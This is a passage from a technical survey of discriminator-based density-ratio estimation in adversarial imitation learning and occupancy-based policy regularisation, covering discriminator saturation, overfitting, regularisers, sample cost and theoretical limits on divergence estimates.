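The discriminator can saturate quickly. Diwan and colleagues froze AMP policies after 0.5, 2 and 5 million samples and retrained the discriminator against each one. It reached 100% accuracy within 75 training iterations, and its estimated probability that the policy's motions came from the expert fell to almost zero. They consider it an open question why adversarial imitation still works as well as it does. They suggest that the discriminator may never become perfect in practice because its data keep changing.

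Explosion and saturation can both occur when the discriminator separates the data almost perfectly, because its logits are then very large. The formula that converts the logit into a reward or penalty determines which failure follows. The table compares two state-action pairs with logits of 10 and 12.

| Quantity | Logit 10 | Logit 12 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL reward, −log D | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| KL penalty, d | 10 | 12 |
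| Ratio in the χ² penalty, e^d | 22,026 | 162,755 |

GAIL's reward is nearly the same for the two pairs. The χ² penalty is more than seven times as large for the second pair, but a difference of 2 between logits this large may be mostly estimation error, which is why ORPO clips its penalty.

In 2020, Arumugam and colleagues applied a general f-divergence method to simulated robots, using reward formulas from image-generating GANs. For the KL divergence of the expert from the policy, the reward grew exponentially with the discriminator's output. For the opposite direction, it grew linearly, also without limit. None of their initial runs with either divergence finished, because the policy gradients exploded. Policy-gradient methods multiply each update by the rewards, which image-generator training does not do, so a few huge rewards can ruin the policy.

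Limiting the size of the gradients let the runs with the first divergence finish, but their policies were worse than those from the eventual solution. With the second divergence, the runs that finished learned almost nothing. The eventual solution was to choose a bounded reward first, a sigmoid between 0 and 1, and then derive the discriminator's loss from it. This moves the awkward scaling into the discriminator's training, where ordinary backpropagation handles it better. With 20 demonstrations that included the expert's actions, the resulting policies came close to expert performance on all four tasks.

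The bounded reward no longer fully estimates the occupancy ratio. For the KL divergence of the expert from the policy, the ideal reward under the new loss is μ_E / μ_π, but a sigmoid cannot exceed 1. In the three-group example, ordinary pairs would receive a reward close to 1 instead of 1.5, unusual pairs 0.45 and exploits 0.05. Even behaviour that the expert never shows would lose at most 1 per step. Bounded rewards remain common in robotics. *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* (2025), whose reward follows AMP's formula, gives stable learning as the reason for the bound.

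### Setting the speed of each network

Each network's learning rate and number of updates per iteration determine how quickly it changes. In the oscillation model with 1% actions, each cycle is 12% smaller than the last when both networks learn at the same speed, 33% smaller when the discriminator is 10 times as fast, and 72% smaller when it is 100 times as fast. A faster discriminator is closer to its optimum for the current policy, so the policy overshoots less.

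The model assumes unlimited data, but with finite data a fast discriminator can become almost perfect and saturate. A good ratio of discriminator updates to policy updates therefore depends on how far apart the two policies are, which changes during training. In practice, researchers search for a setting that works. Arumugam and colleagues tried 1, 5 and 10 passes over the data for the discriminator, 5 and 10 for the policy, and two discriminator learning rates, running each combination 10 times. Luo and colleagues, following the DAC settings, started the learning rate at 0.001 and halved it every 100,000 gradient steps.

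A replay buffer, which stores samples from earlier policies, also slows the discriminator by making its training data change gradually. But the discriminator then compares the reference with a mixture of past policies. Suppose half of the stored samples in the three-group example come from the start of training, when the policy matched the reference. The estimated ratio for exploits would be 10.5 instead of 20, and the χ² estimate would be half its true value. This lag matters less in imitation, where the ratios approach 1 as training succeeds. ORPO avoids the lag by collecting new trajectories at every iteration, which requires more simulation.

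### With a task reward and a start at the reference

The discriminator is less likely to saturate at the start of training in policy regularisation than in imitation. A GAIL policy usually starts with random behaviour, which a discriminator can easily tell from an expert's. An ORPO policy normally starts as a copy of the reference, so there is no difference to detect and the correct logit is zero everywhere. Saturation becomes a risk only later, if the task reward leads the policy to states that the reference rarely visits.

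The fixed task reward also keeps part of the policy's objective constant. Diwan and colleagues found that adding a task reward made late training more predictable in NEAR, their alternative to AMP, and suggested that this constant part was the reason. In runs where the learned reward used one fixed noise level, the standard deviation of the pose error fell from 0.22 to 0.02 metres for walking and from 0.18 to 0.04 for running. But the learned reward was already fixed in those runs, so a simpler explanation is that the task reward directly rewarded the policy for moving forward and staying upright.

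The delay that causes oscillation remains when the policy also optimises a task reward. When the policy moves towards an exploit, the penalty still reflects its earlier, more cautious behaviour, so the policy goes too far before the penalty catches up. It may then retreat too far for the same reason. A larger penalty weight λ makes the policy react more strongly to the discriminator, so it should worsen oscillation. This may have contributed to ORPO's poor results at large weights in the glucose simulation. Laidlaw and colleagues tested one extra iteration of delay and found only slight harm, but they used well-chosen weights.

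C-GAIL's penalty suits imitation because it disappears as D settles at 0.5. In policy regularisation, D should not settle at 0.5, so the penalty would keep distorting the estimated ratio. The next table shows how the penalty would change a fully trained discriminator in the three-group example.

| Strength k | Estimated ratio for exploits | χ² estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 3.84 |
| 0.1 | 19.1 | 3.66 |
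| 1 | 11.8 | 2.18 |
| 10 | 1.75 | 0.13 |

All three non-zero strengths worked well for imitation, but with k = 10 a method like ORPO would detect almost none of the divergence. A designer who wanted steadier training would need to keep k small or reduce it over time.

### Score and energy methods

Some newer methods replace the classifier with a denoising network. They add random noise to recorded states and train the network by ordinary regression to predict that noise. The network's predictions approximate the score, the direction in which the log-probability of the data rises fastest.

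In *Diffusing States and Matching Scores*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) train one such network on the expert's states and another on the states of all the learner's previous policies. Their method, SMILING, adds noise to a state and sets the policy's penalty to the expert network's average squared error minus the learner network's. The penalty is high for states that resemble those of the previous policies but not those of the expert.

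The paper still formulates this approach as a two-player game, although the abstract contrasts it with adversarial training, and the learner's network has to be retrained as the policy changes. It improves on adversarial training because each round solves a regression problem with a stable target instead of separating two datasets. Wu and colleagues compared SMILING with DAC on six simulated control tasks, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm and similar network sizes. The policies learned from five episodes of expert states. SMILING matched the expert and outperformed every alternative on five tasks. On the sixth, a humanoid learning to sit, no method reached the expert's level, but SMILING converged fastest. On a running task, DAC learned faster at first but oscillated heavily after 2 million steps, and SMILING overtook it before 3 million. DiffAIL failed on all four humanoid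 tasks when its network weights diverged to infinity.

SMILING could in principle supply an occupancy penalty. By a standard identity for diffusion models, if both networks are exact and the noise eventually erases the original state, the cost times the duration of the noising process equals the log ratio of the learner's state occupancy to the expert's. This is also the optimal logit of a state-only discriminator, except that SMILING's learner occupancy comes from a mixture of past policies. However, the published implementation rescales the costs in each batch to mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Policy regularisation would need the original values so that larger divergences produce stronger penalties.

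NEAR trains its reward network before the policy, using only the expert's motions. The network learns an energy function, a score for how closely a motion resembles the expert's, at 50 noise levels. Policy training starts at a high noise level, so that even a poor policy receives useful feedback. When the policy's average reward improves by a set percentage, the algorithm switches to a lower noise level, and it switches back if the reward drops by a set percentage. These switches bring back some of the instability, and Diwan and colleagues report that rewards often fell suddenly at the lower noise levels. The table gives the average pose error in metres at the end of training, with the standard deviation across five runs.

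| Task | Motion clips | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 ± 0.15 | 0.51 ± 0.07 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 ± 0.17 | 0.65 ± 0.01 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 0.32 ± 0.01 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 ± 0.15 | 0.82 ± 0.09 |
| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 ± 0.39 | 0.41 ± 0.01 |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.10 |

NEAR's motions were closer to the expert's in smoothness on four of the six tasks, but its pose errors varied more between runs on five of them. A fixed reward function therefore did not make the final results more consistent. NEAR took 25 minutes in total to train for walking, compared with 18 for AMP. NEAR did better when a task reward was added. When the character had to run to a target, NEAR's average task return was 1.74, compared with −0.15 for AMP.

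A reward that depends only on the reference data also omits the policy's half of the occupancy ratio. Suppose a designer used −λ · log μ_ref as a fixed penalty in the three-group example, with proxy rewards of 1, 0 and 2. Each visit to an exploit would incur a penalty of 4.6λ, however often the policy went there. For λ below about 0.22, the best policy would spend all its time in exploits, and above that value it would spend all its time in ordinary pairs. A KL penalty per visit rises as visits become more frequent, so it can keep the policy at a mix of the two.

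*FMP* (2026) describes Score-Matching Motion Priors, which derive a reward from a frozen diffusion model that designers can reuse across tasks, whereas an adversarial prior needs retraining for every policy. *FMP* also trains its model in advance, and adds an explicit reference motion that a designer can inspect and adjust. The similarly named *Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (2026) fits its model during training, using the current policy's data, so its reward still changes. *PDM* (2026) keeps the discriminator but takes its reference samples from a second policy, which tracks the recorded motions in simulation so that the samples are physically possible for the robot.

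All of these methods were designed for imitation or for controlling the style of a robot's movement. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Diwan and colleagues tested theirs as a penalty against reward hacking, so their results do not show whether the estimates would stay accurate while a policy optimised a flawed proxy reward.

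## Discriminator overfitting and reliance on irrelevant features

A discriminator overfits when it separates its training samples better than the optimal discriminator for the two occupancies would. In the three-group example, the optimal discriminator has a logistic loss of 1.229, so a network with a training loss far below that has fitted individual samples. In a continuous state space, almost no two samples are identical, so a flexible network can give every sample from the trained policy a large positive logit and every reference sample a large negative one, even if both sets came from the same policy.

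Memorisation affects the penalty directly because ORPO calculates it on the same policy trajectories that it has just used to train the discriminator. If memorisation raised every logit on those trajectories by 1, the KL estimate would rise from 0.52 to 1.52 and the χ² estimate from 3.84 to 12.2. In practice the increase would be uneven. An ordinary sample whose logit jumps from −0.41 to 3 receives the same penalty as an exploit, so the policy learns to avoid harmless or useful behaviour because of sampling noise.

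A simple case shows how large the error can be. Suppose the state-action pairs are divided into many equally common cells, the discriminator fits each cell separately, and both datasets are drawn from the reference policy, so every true ratio is 1 and both true divergences are 0. With an average of 100 samples per cell from each dataset, the KL estimate would average about 0.01 and the χ² estimate about 0.02. With 10 samples per cell, they would average about 0.1 and 0.24.

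ORPO divides its χ² penalty by √χ̂², so even small estimates like these can produce a large penalty. With 100 samples per cell, noise alone would give the penalty a standard deviation of about λ, which is as large as the penalty a real difference would produce. More data would not reduce this effect, because √χ̂² shrinks along with the noise.

### Fixed logs and fresh reference data

The risk of overfitting is greater when the reference data are a fixed log, such as recordings of human drivers. The discriminator trains on the same reference samples at every iteration, while the policy's samples keep changing. Once it has memorised the log, it classifies anything outside the log as the trained policy's behaviour, so even a perfect copy of the reference policy would receive a penalty.

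Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this by collecting new data from the reference policy at every iteration. The discriminator can still overfit within an iteration, but details it memorises from one batch do not help it classify the next. Memorisation would be a serious risk if the reference data never changed, because the discriminator has more than 66,000 weights and each iteration in the pandemic simulation supplies only 3,860 steps from the policy.

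Imitation learning usually has to reuse the same recorded expert data. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) analyses an imitation algorithm that adds a quadratic penalty on the learned reward, weighted by how often the expert and the learner visit each state-action pair. The penalty controls the estimation error this reuse causes.

### Features unrelated to the task

A discriminator can also distinguish two policies by features irrelevant to the task, such as the lighting in a room. Some of these differences are real, so more data would only make the discriminator more confident. For example, if the reference recordings show a light-coloured robot gripper and the trained policy uses a dark one, the two sets of images do not overlap and their true χ² divergence is infinite.

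In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the problem with simulated robot arms that learned from camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. GAIL could learn to lift a red block, but failed to do so when two irrelevant blocks were also on the table, because the discriminator had memorised the initial block positions in all 100 demonstrations. Performance improved considerably when the policy's training episodes started from block positions copied from the demonstrations, because the discriminator could no longer use those positions to identify the expert's episodes.

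The discriminator tends to rely more on irrelevant features as training progresses. At first the policy behaves very differently from the expert, so relevant features are enough to tell them apart. As the policy improves, those features become less informative and the irrelevant ones account for more of the discriminator's output. Żołna and colleagues reduced this effect by ending an episode early once the discriminator's score suggested success, which kept successful behaviour rare in the policy's data.

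The main repair, TRAIL, uses two constraining sets, one from the expert and one from the policy, that differ only in irrelevant features. The first 10 frames of each episode work well because little of the task has been done by then. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, TRAIL reverses the discriminator's training objective on them, so the discriminator unlearns whatever distinguishes the two sets. The next table compares TRAIL with GAIL, both using early stopping. Scores are the best average reward, out of 200, in the first 12 hours of training. Image distortion means random changes such as cropping, rotation and altered brightness.

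| Task | Method | With image distortion | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | GAIL | 165 | 115 |
| Lift | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Lift with extra blocks | GAIL | 30 | 5 |
| Lift with extra blocks | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

With the extra blocks, TRAIL succeeded only when combined with image distortion, so the constraining sets were necessary but not sufficient. Żołna and colleagues also tried spectral normalisation, a general-purpose regulariser described below, which helped GAIL slightly but did not prevent it from failing with the extra blocks. They argue that no general-purpose regulariser can prevent this failure, because the discriminator must be able to locate blocks to judge whether the robot has lifted the right one.

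Jaegle, Sulsky and colleagues (2021), in *Imitation by Predicting Observations*, found the same weakness with non-image observations. They appended 8 or 16 random binary digits to each observation and held them constant through the episode. The expert's digits came from a small pool of patterns, while the learner's could form any pattern. With 8 digits and a pool of 10 patterns, a version of GAIL with a gradient penalty performed much worse than it did without the digits. An information bottleneck in the discriminator did not remove the sensitivity.

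Their own method, FORM, was more robust. It replaces the discriminator with two models that predict the next observation, one for the expert and one for the learner, and rewards transitions that are more probable under the expert's model. Constant digits are easy to predict from the previous observation, so they hardly affect the reward. For policy regularisation, however, FORM would have the same weakness as the action-distribution KL penalty. If observations contain the full state, the average gap between the two models' log-probabilities cannot exceed that KL, so FORM would also miss the slow drift in the insulin example.

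In traffic, other vehicles can act as irrelevant features. *DecompGAIL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated car that drives realistically but gets a low score because two neighbouring cars collide. Interactions among neighbours grow roughly with the square of the number of neighbours, so the reward becomes noisier in dense traffic. The discriminator in *DecompGAIL* scores each car only against the map and against each neighbour separately. This made training steadier and achieved state-of-the-art realism on a 2025 benchmark of simulated driving.

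Theorem 5.1 still holds after inputs are removed if neither reward depends on them, because the same proof applies to the remaining features. The bound also becomes tighter, since the divergence can only fall. But the designer does not know the true reward and may remove something that matters. TRAIL's use of early frames carries a similar risk, because an exploit in the first few steps of an episode would become harder to detect. In *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, Ovinnikov and Buhmann propose a more general approach that favours features whose relationship to the expert label stays the same across settings.

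### What each regulariser limits

Most other remedies make the discriminator less flexible without specifying which features to ignore.

| Regulariser | How it works | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | Penalises slopes that differ from a target, at random blends of policy and reference samples | How fast the logit changes between the two datasets |
| Spectral normalisation | Divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value | How fast the logit can change anywhere |
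| Weight decay | Shrinks all weights towards zero at each update | The size of the weights |
| Dropout | Sets a random share of inputs or hidden units to zero during training | Dependence on any single input or unit |
| Input noise | Adds random noise to the samples | Use of differences smaller than the noise |
| Variational bottleneck | Passes samples through a noisy encoding with limited capacity | How much information about each sample reaches the classifier |

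Spectral normalisation gives the clearest guarantee. A matrix's largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input, and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains that the product of these values across layers bounds how fast the network's output can change. If spectral normalisation sets every value to 1 and the activation functions are standard, two samples a distance of 1 apart have logits that differ by at most 1, so their estimated ratios differ by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7.

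### The variational discriminator bottleneck

Fixed input noise has to be the right size. Too little has no effect when the policies are far apart, and too much hides real differences. Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, made the amount adjust itself. An encoder network turns each sample x into a bell-shaped distribution E(z | x), and the discriminator classifies a random draw z from it. The training objective is

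minimise L + β · (average of KL(E(z | x) ‖ N(0, I)) − I_c)

L is the logistic loss and N(0, I) is a standard normal distribution. The average KL, taken over equal numbers of samples from both policies, is an upper bound on the information z carries about x. After each update, β rises if this average exceeds the budget I_c and falls, to a minimum of zero, if it is below. Peng and colleagues set I_c to 0.5, which rules out perfect classification between two equally common classes because that needs one bit, or 0.69 nats.

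They trained simulated humanoids to copy single motion clips. The table shows the average error in joint rotation, in radians, over three runs.

| Method | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| GAIL with input noise | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| GAIL with gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
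| Bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Bottleneck and gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Hand-designed reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The bottleneck cut GAIL's error by roughly half or more on every skill except running, where the error was already small. Adjusting β during training worked better than any fixed value tested. Large fixed values sped up early learning but led to worse final policies. When the demonstration was a video, the bottleneck was the only tested method that learned to run.

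These results measure how well a policy copies a clip, which does not require an accurate occupancy ratio. A limit of 0.5 would be restrictive even in the three-group example, because identifying a sample's group takes 0.73 on average in the same units. The encoding would have to make some of the groups harder to tell apart, and the designer does not choose which ones.

### Which regularisers have helped

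The largest comparison is still the 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues, which covered more than 500,000 agents and varied more than 50 design choices. They gave each agent 11 demonstrations and compared seven regularisers with no regularisation. The seven include all those in the table above except input noise and the bottleneck.

Spectral normalisation performed best overall. Gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay were close behind and performed about equally well, which was surprising because dropout and weight decay come from ordinary supervised learning. The best settings were unusually strong. The best dropout setting removed 50% of the inputs and 75% of the hidden units, and the best weight decay was far larger than is normal in supervised learning.

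On the four easiest tasks, well-tuned agents needed no regulariser at all. Regularisation mattered more for the humanoid and for tasks with a robotic hand. Jaegle and colleagues found a similar pattern in average returns without any irrelevant digits:

| Task | Expert | No regulariser | Gradient penalty | Bottleneck | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, run | 952 | 950 | 948 | 949 | 949 |
| Humanoid, stand | 906 | 5 | 856 | 258 | 864 |
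| Humanoid, walk | 810 | 1 | 798 | 658 | 796 |
| Humanoid, run | 737 | 1 | 683 | 677 | 692 |

A low discriminator learning rate can partly replace a regulariser. When Orsini and colleagues trained without a regulariser, they got the best results with a discriminator learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. A comparison that keeps the discriminator's learning rate fixed can therefore exaggerate the benefit of regularisation.

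Results also depended on whether the demonstrations came from trained policies or people. With human demonstrations, regularisation helped more, and smaller discriminators with lower learning rates did better. The best method was no longer spectral normalisation but a loss function that assumes some of the policy's samples are already as good as the expert's. Adding actions to the discriminator's input usually helped with demonstrations from trained policies but hurt with human ones. People pause, vary their speed and decide when a task is finished, so their data contain many features unrelated to task performance that a discriminator can use to tell them from the policy's. The human data covered only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, but the results are a reason for caution when the reference data record human behaviour.

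A 2025 test by Chirra and colleagues contradicts the earlier ranking. They trained agents on three small Atari-style games, using the regulariser settings from the 2021 study. Their own method, DAIL, uses the same discriminator but a reward bounded between 0 and 1. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and a score of 1 matches the expert.

| Regulariser | GAIL | DAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
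| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |

A regulariser that suits one reward formula can be a poor choice for another. GAIL did best with no regulariser and very badly with spectral normalisation, while DAIL scored the same with spectral normalisation as with no regulariser. One possible cause is that spectral normalisation kept the logits small. GAIL's reward would then be close to 0.69 at every step, which mostly rewards long episodes, and episodes in these games varied in length. Settings tuned for simulated robots may also have transferred badly to these games.

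Recent applications give weaker evidence. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) reports better stability and performance with spectral normalisation but does not test this rigorously. *Understanding electricity consumption behaviour through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines spectral normalisation, dropout and several other measures in one discriminator, so their separate effects are unclear. It also softens the class labels from 0 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.9, and replaces the logistic loss with a hinge loss, which stops training the discriminator on samples it already separates by a sufficient margin. Both changes suit imitation but would distort an occupancy penalty. Even with a logistic loss, the softened labels would cap the estimated ratio at 9 unless the designer corrected for them.

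### How smoothing understates large ratios

Although overfitting overstates the divergence, making the discriminator too smooth understates it. In the next table, the ordinary, unusual and exploit groups are at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and the logit can change only by a limited amount per unit of distance. The table shows the best discriminator under each limit, assuming unlimited data.

| Limit on slope | Estimated ratio for exploits | KL estimate | χ² estimate |
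|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.52 | 3.84 |
| 2 | 16.9 | 0.49 | 3.24 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

With a limit of 1, KL falls by almost half and χ² by more than three quarters. The drop is larger for χ² because most of its value comes from the exploits, whose ratio is compressed the most.

ORPO's division by √χ̂² offsets part of this error. In the version with e^d − 1, the penalty per visit to an exploit falls from 9.69λ to 4.59λ at a limit of 1, and to 2.63λ at a limit of 0.5. With the recommended λ of 0.28 and the earlier proxy rewards, exploits would receive a training reward of 0.72 at a limit of 1, still below the 1.08 for ordinary pairs. At a limit of 0.5 they would receive 1.26, above the 1.09 for ordinary pairs, so the penalty would no longer prevent reward hacking. Training against the discriminator also favours policies that visit the pairs whose ratios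 the discriminator understates most.

Unlike an imitation reward, an occupancy penalty has to stay accurate at large ratios. Better imitation returns are therefore not a sufficient reason to add a regulariser to ORPO, whose published loss function has none.

### Checks on a trained discriminator

The simplest check for overfitting is to keep some trajectories out of training and compare the discriminator's loss on them with its training loss. Whole trajectories are needed because consecutive steps are so similar that a random split of steps would put near-copies on both sides. A discriminator that outputs a logit of zero everywhere has a loss of 1.386, so a held-out loss above that is worse than having no discriminator. Żołna and colleagues ran a related check with 25 extra demonstrations. GAIL's discriminator gave the training demonstrations a probability close to 1 of being the expert's,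 but gave the extra ones less than 0.5. TRAIL's scored both sets about equally.

Held-out loss alone is not enough for χ², because a large error in the exploits' logit barely changes the loss. A practitioner should also compare the divergence estimates on training and held-out policy samples. To avoid scoring training samples altogether, one can split each batch in half, train a discriminator on each half, and use each discriminator to calculate the penalty for the other half. This requires a second network and leaves each network with half as much data.

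A second check is to train the discriminator on two independent samples from the reference policy, with the usual sample sizes and number of updates. With a fixed log, one can split the trajectories into two sets. The true divergence is zero, so repeating the test shows how large the estimate can get from noise alone. The test cannot detect excessive smoothing, because a discriminator that always outputs zero would pass it.

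Planting a known difference between two datasets tests whether the discriminator underestimates the divergence. The tester chooses a kind of behaviour that makes up 1% of the reference data, then discards enough of the other samples in one dataset to raise that behaviour's share to 20%. Relative to an independent, unaltered reference sample, the true ratio is 20 for the chosen behaviour and 0.81 for everything else, and the true χ² is 3.65. An estimate far below 3.65 means the discriminator is too smooth, has too little data or has not trained for long enough. The test is most informative if the chosen behaviour resembles a plausible exploit.

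One can check for irrelevant features by training a separate discriminator on only the first state of each episode. Two policies run in the same simulator have the same distribution of first states, so the discriminator's held-out accuracy should be close to 50%. If the reference data are logs from another hospital or season, accuracy well above 50% indicates a difference that neither policy caused.

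## Sample cost and the problem of little overlap

Estimating an occupancy penalty with a discriminator requires more simulation and training than computing an action-distribution penalty. The action-distribution penalty requires no extra simulation or training, because the two policy networks give exact action probabilities for every state already visited.

An occupancy penalty needs reference samples, fresh samples from the current policy, and enough gradient updates to fit the discriminator to both. PPO already collects the policy samples. Collecting the reference samples roughly doubles the amount of simulation in ORPO, adding about 50 million steps over a glucose run with a batch size of 100,000 steps. When Liu and colleagues trained the discriminator more thoroughly, total training time rose from about 7 hours to 37 in the glucose simulation and from 5 to 10 in the traffic simulation.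 Their own method also needs a second independent batch from the current policy at each iteration, because squaring the average of a single batch gives a biased estimate of the squared mean.

The discriminator has the advantage of needing only samples from the reference policy, not its action probabilities. If the reference data are a log of human driving, for example, an action-distribution penalty requires first training a model to imitate the drivers.

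### Why rare states dominate the cost

In the three-group example, the reference policy visits exploits 1% of the time, so 100 independent reference samples contain none with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The policy's own batch would contain about 20. With no reference exploits to classify, the logistic loss keeps falling as the exploits' logit rises, so a flexible discriminator's estimate of the ratio grows without bound. Constraining the discriminator keeps the estimate finite, but the constraint then determines its value. For example, if the groups sit one unit apart and the logit's slope cannot exceed 1, the estimated ratio for exploits will be e times that for the unusual group, whatever the true ratio is.

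With 300 samples, the probability of missing the exploits falls to 5%, but a few exploits are not enough to measure the ratio. A thousand reference samples contain about 10 exploits, give or take 3. If the policy's batch contains 200 exploits, the estimated ratio could easily be from 15 to 29.

These figures assume independent samples, but steps within a trajectory are not independent, so for rare behaviour the number of separate visits matters more than the number of steps. Suppose each visit to the exploit group lasts 50 steps on average. A batch of 3,860 steps, the size ORPO used for the pandemic simulation, would then contain an average of about 39 exploit steps but fewer than one visit. The probability that the batch contains no exploit steps would be about 0.46.

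### Sampling error of the KL and χ² estimates

Even a perfect discriminator leaves sampling error, because the divergence estimates are averages over a finite number of policy samples. In the three-group example, the quantity averaged for χ² has a mean of 3.84 and a standard deviation of 7.6 per sample. More than 99% of its variance comes from whether a sample is an exploit. The quantity averaged for KL has a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 1.3.

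A real discriminator must also learn the ratio from the same limited data. Write w for the true occupancy ratio, and suppose the discriminator fits each group separately to n independent samples from each policy. For large n, the variances of the two estimates are then approximately

Var(χ² estimate) ≈ [Var_ref(w²) + 4 · Var_π(w)] / n

Var(KL estimate) ≈ [Var_ref(w) + Var_π(log w)] / n

The first term in each bracket is the error from reference samples and the second is the error from policy samples. The χ² formula contains the variance of the squared ratio, which is very large when a few pairs have large ratios. In the KL formula, Var_ref(w) is the χ² divergence. The table shows how many samples from each policy would reduce the standard error to 10% of the true divergence.

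| Situation | Samples for χ² | Samples for KL |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio known exactly | 390 | 660 |
| Ratio learned, unlimited reference samples | 1,560 | 660 |
| Ratio learned from equal samples | 12,250 | 2,110 |
| As above, but exploits make up 0.1% of the reference | 102,000 | 4,900 |

When the ratio is known, χ² needs fewer samples than KL for the same relative error. When the ratio has to be learned, χ² needs more, because its estimate depends heavily on the reference policy's few exploits. A reference batch of 12,250 samples contains about 120 exploits, and that count has a relative error of about 9%. If exploits were ten times rarer, the estimate would need about eight times as much data. All the sample sizes for learned ratios would be larger if steps were correlated or if the network had to learn the groups.

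ORPO's division by √χ̂² offsets part of this error, as it does with excessive smoothing. When exploits account for nearly all of the divergence, a 16% error in the ratio causes an error of about 8% in the penalty per visit. The division does not help when the reference batch contains no exploits.

### A bound on the discriminator's error

Theorem 2 of Liu and colleagues bounds the error in the learned ratio ŵ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

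E_ref[|ŵ − w|] ≤ C · √(γ′ + √(log(M/δ) / n))

Here n is the smaller of the two sample sizes. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- All samples are independent, both within each policy's batch and between the two.
- Some setting of the discriminator's weights gives the exact log ratio.
- The true ratio and every ratio the discriminator can output lie between two fixed positive numbers, α and β.
- A finite set of M functions approximates every possible discriminator from above, with a small average error. The term γ′ comes from this error and does not shrink as n grows.

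The theorem also requires training to reach the lowest possible loss on the data. If γ′ is negligible, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. The same term appears in the convergence result for the full algorithm, whose error is of order 1/T + 1/N + n^(−1/4) after T iterations with N samples per policy update. The discriminator's term shrinks the most slowly, since doubling T or N halves the corresponding term.

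The theorem describes how the error bound shrinks with sample size, but it is no use for choosing a batch size. With the published constants and the three-group example's values of α = 0.67 and β = 20, the bound falls below 1 only with more than 10¹⁴ samples, even with γ′ set to zero. The true error may also shrink faster than the bound. In the three-group calculation, the error shrinks as n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as much data.

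The bound averages the error over the reference policy's samples, which gives exploits little weight. A discriminator that estimated their ratio as 1 instead of 20 would add 0.19 to this average. The same mistake would add 3.8 to an average over the trained policy's samples, as used in the χ² estimate. The assumption of a bounded ratio is also least realistic when the trained policy has found states the reference never visits, which is when the penalty matters most.

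### Policies that are far apart

Classifiers have a related difficulty when two distributions barely overlap. Rhodes and colleagues call this the density-chasm problem and observed it once the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats, the unit of KL with natural logarithms. In one test, they compared two bell curves with the same centre, one a million times narrower than the other. The classifier had the correct formula and only one number to learn, yet 10,000 samples from each curve gave a badly wrong estimate. Increasing the number of samples exponentially reduced the error only linearly.

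Their repair, telescoping density-ratio estimation, replaces one easy classification problem with several harder ones. It builds a chain of intermediate datasets between the two originals, for example by blending random pairs of samples:

x_k = √(1 − α_k²) · x_π + α_k · x_ref

The weight α_k rises from 0 to 1 along the chain, and a classifier is trained for each pair of neighbouring datasets to tell them apart. Multiplying the classifiers' estimated ratios estimates the ratio between the two ends of the chain, because the intermediate distributions cancel. Adding their logits gives the log of that estimate. In the bell-curve test, telescoping with 100 samples was more accurate than a single classifier with 100,000. On a problem with 320 variables, it remained accurate at 80 nats, while single classifiers became severely inaccurate above 20. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions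 with High Discrepancy* (2023) also addresses the problem of little overlap, using a classifier with more than two classes.

Telescoping would help an occupancy penalty less than these results suggest. If every classifier in the chain fits each group separately, the intermediate counts cancel and the product equals a single classifier's estimate. The gain therefore depends on how well the networks generalise, and a chain cannot make up for exploits missing from the reference data. Each classifier must also score samples unlike those it trained on, although Rhodes and colleagues did not find this a problem. If the policy started as a copy of the reference, versions saved earlier in training could provide the intermediate distributions. These would be more realistic than blends of unrelated traffic states, but each link would need its own classifier and data.

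### The log n limit

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on any method that computes a lower bound on KL(μ_π ‖ μ_ref) from n independent reference samples. If the bound holds with high confidence for every pair of distributions, it will almost never exceed log n, even if the method knows μ_π exactly.

The proof alters the reference so that it behaves like the trained policy a fraction 1/n of the time and like the original reference otherwise. With probability at least 1/4, and about 0.37 when n is large, none of the n samples comes from the added part. The data then look exactly like data from the original reference, so a valid bound must also hold for the altered one. The altered reference visits every state-action pair at least 1/n times as often as the trained policy does, so the occupancy ratio cannot exceed n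 and the KL divergence cannot exceed log n. By the same argument, no such method can certify a χ² divergence above n − 1.

The limit is 8.3 nats for 3,860 samples and 11.5 nats for 100,000. Certifying 20 nats would take about 485 million samples. An estimator can report a value above the limit only by relying on assumptions about the distributions, as telescoping did in the bell-curve test when it started from the correct formula.

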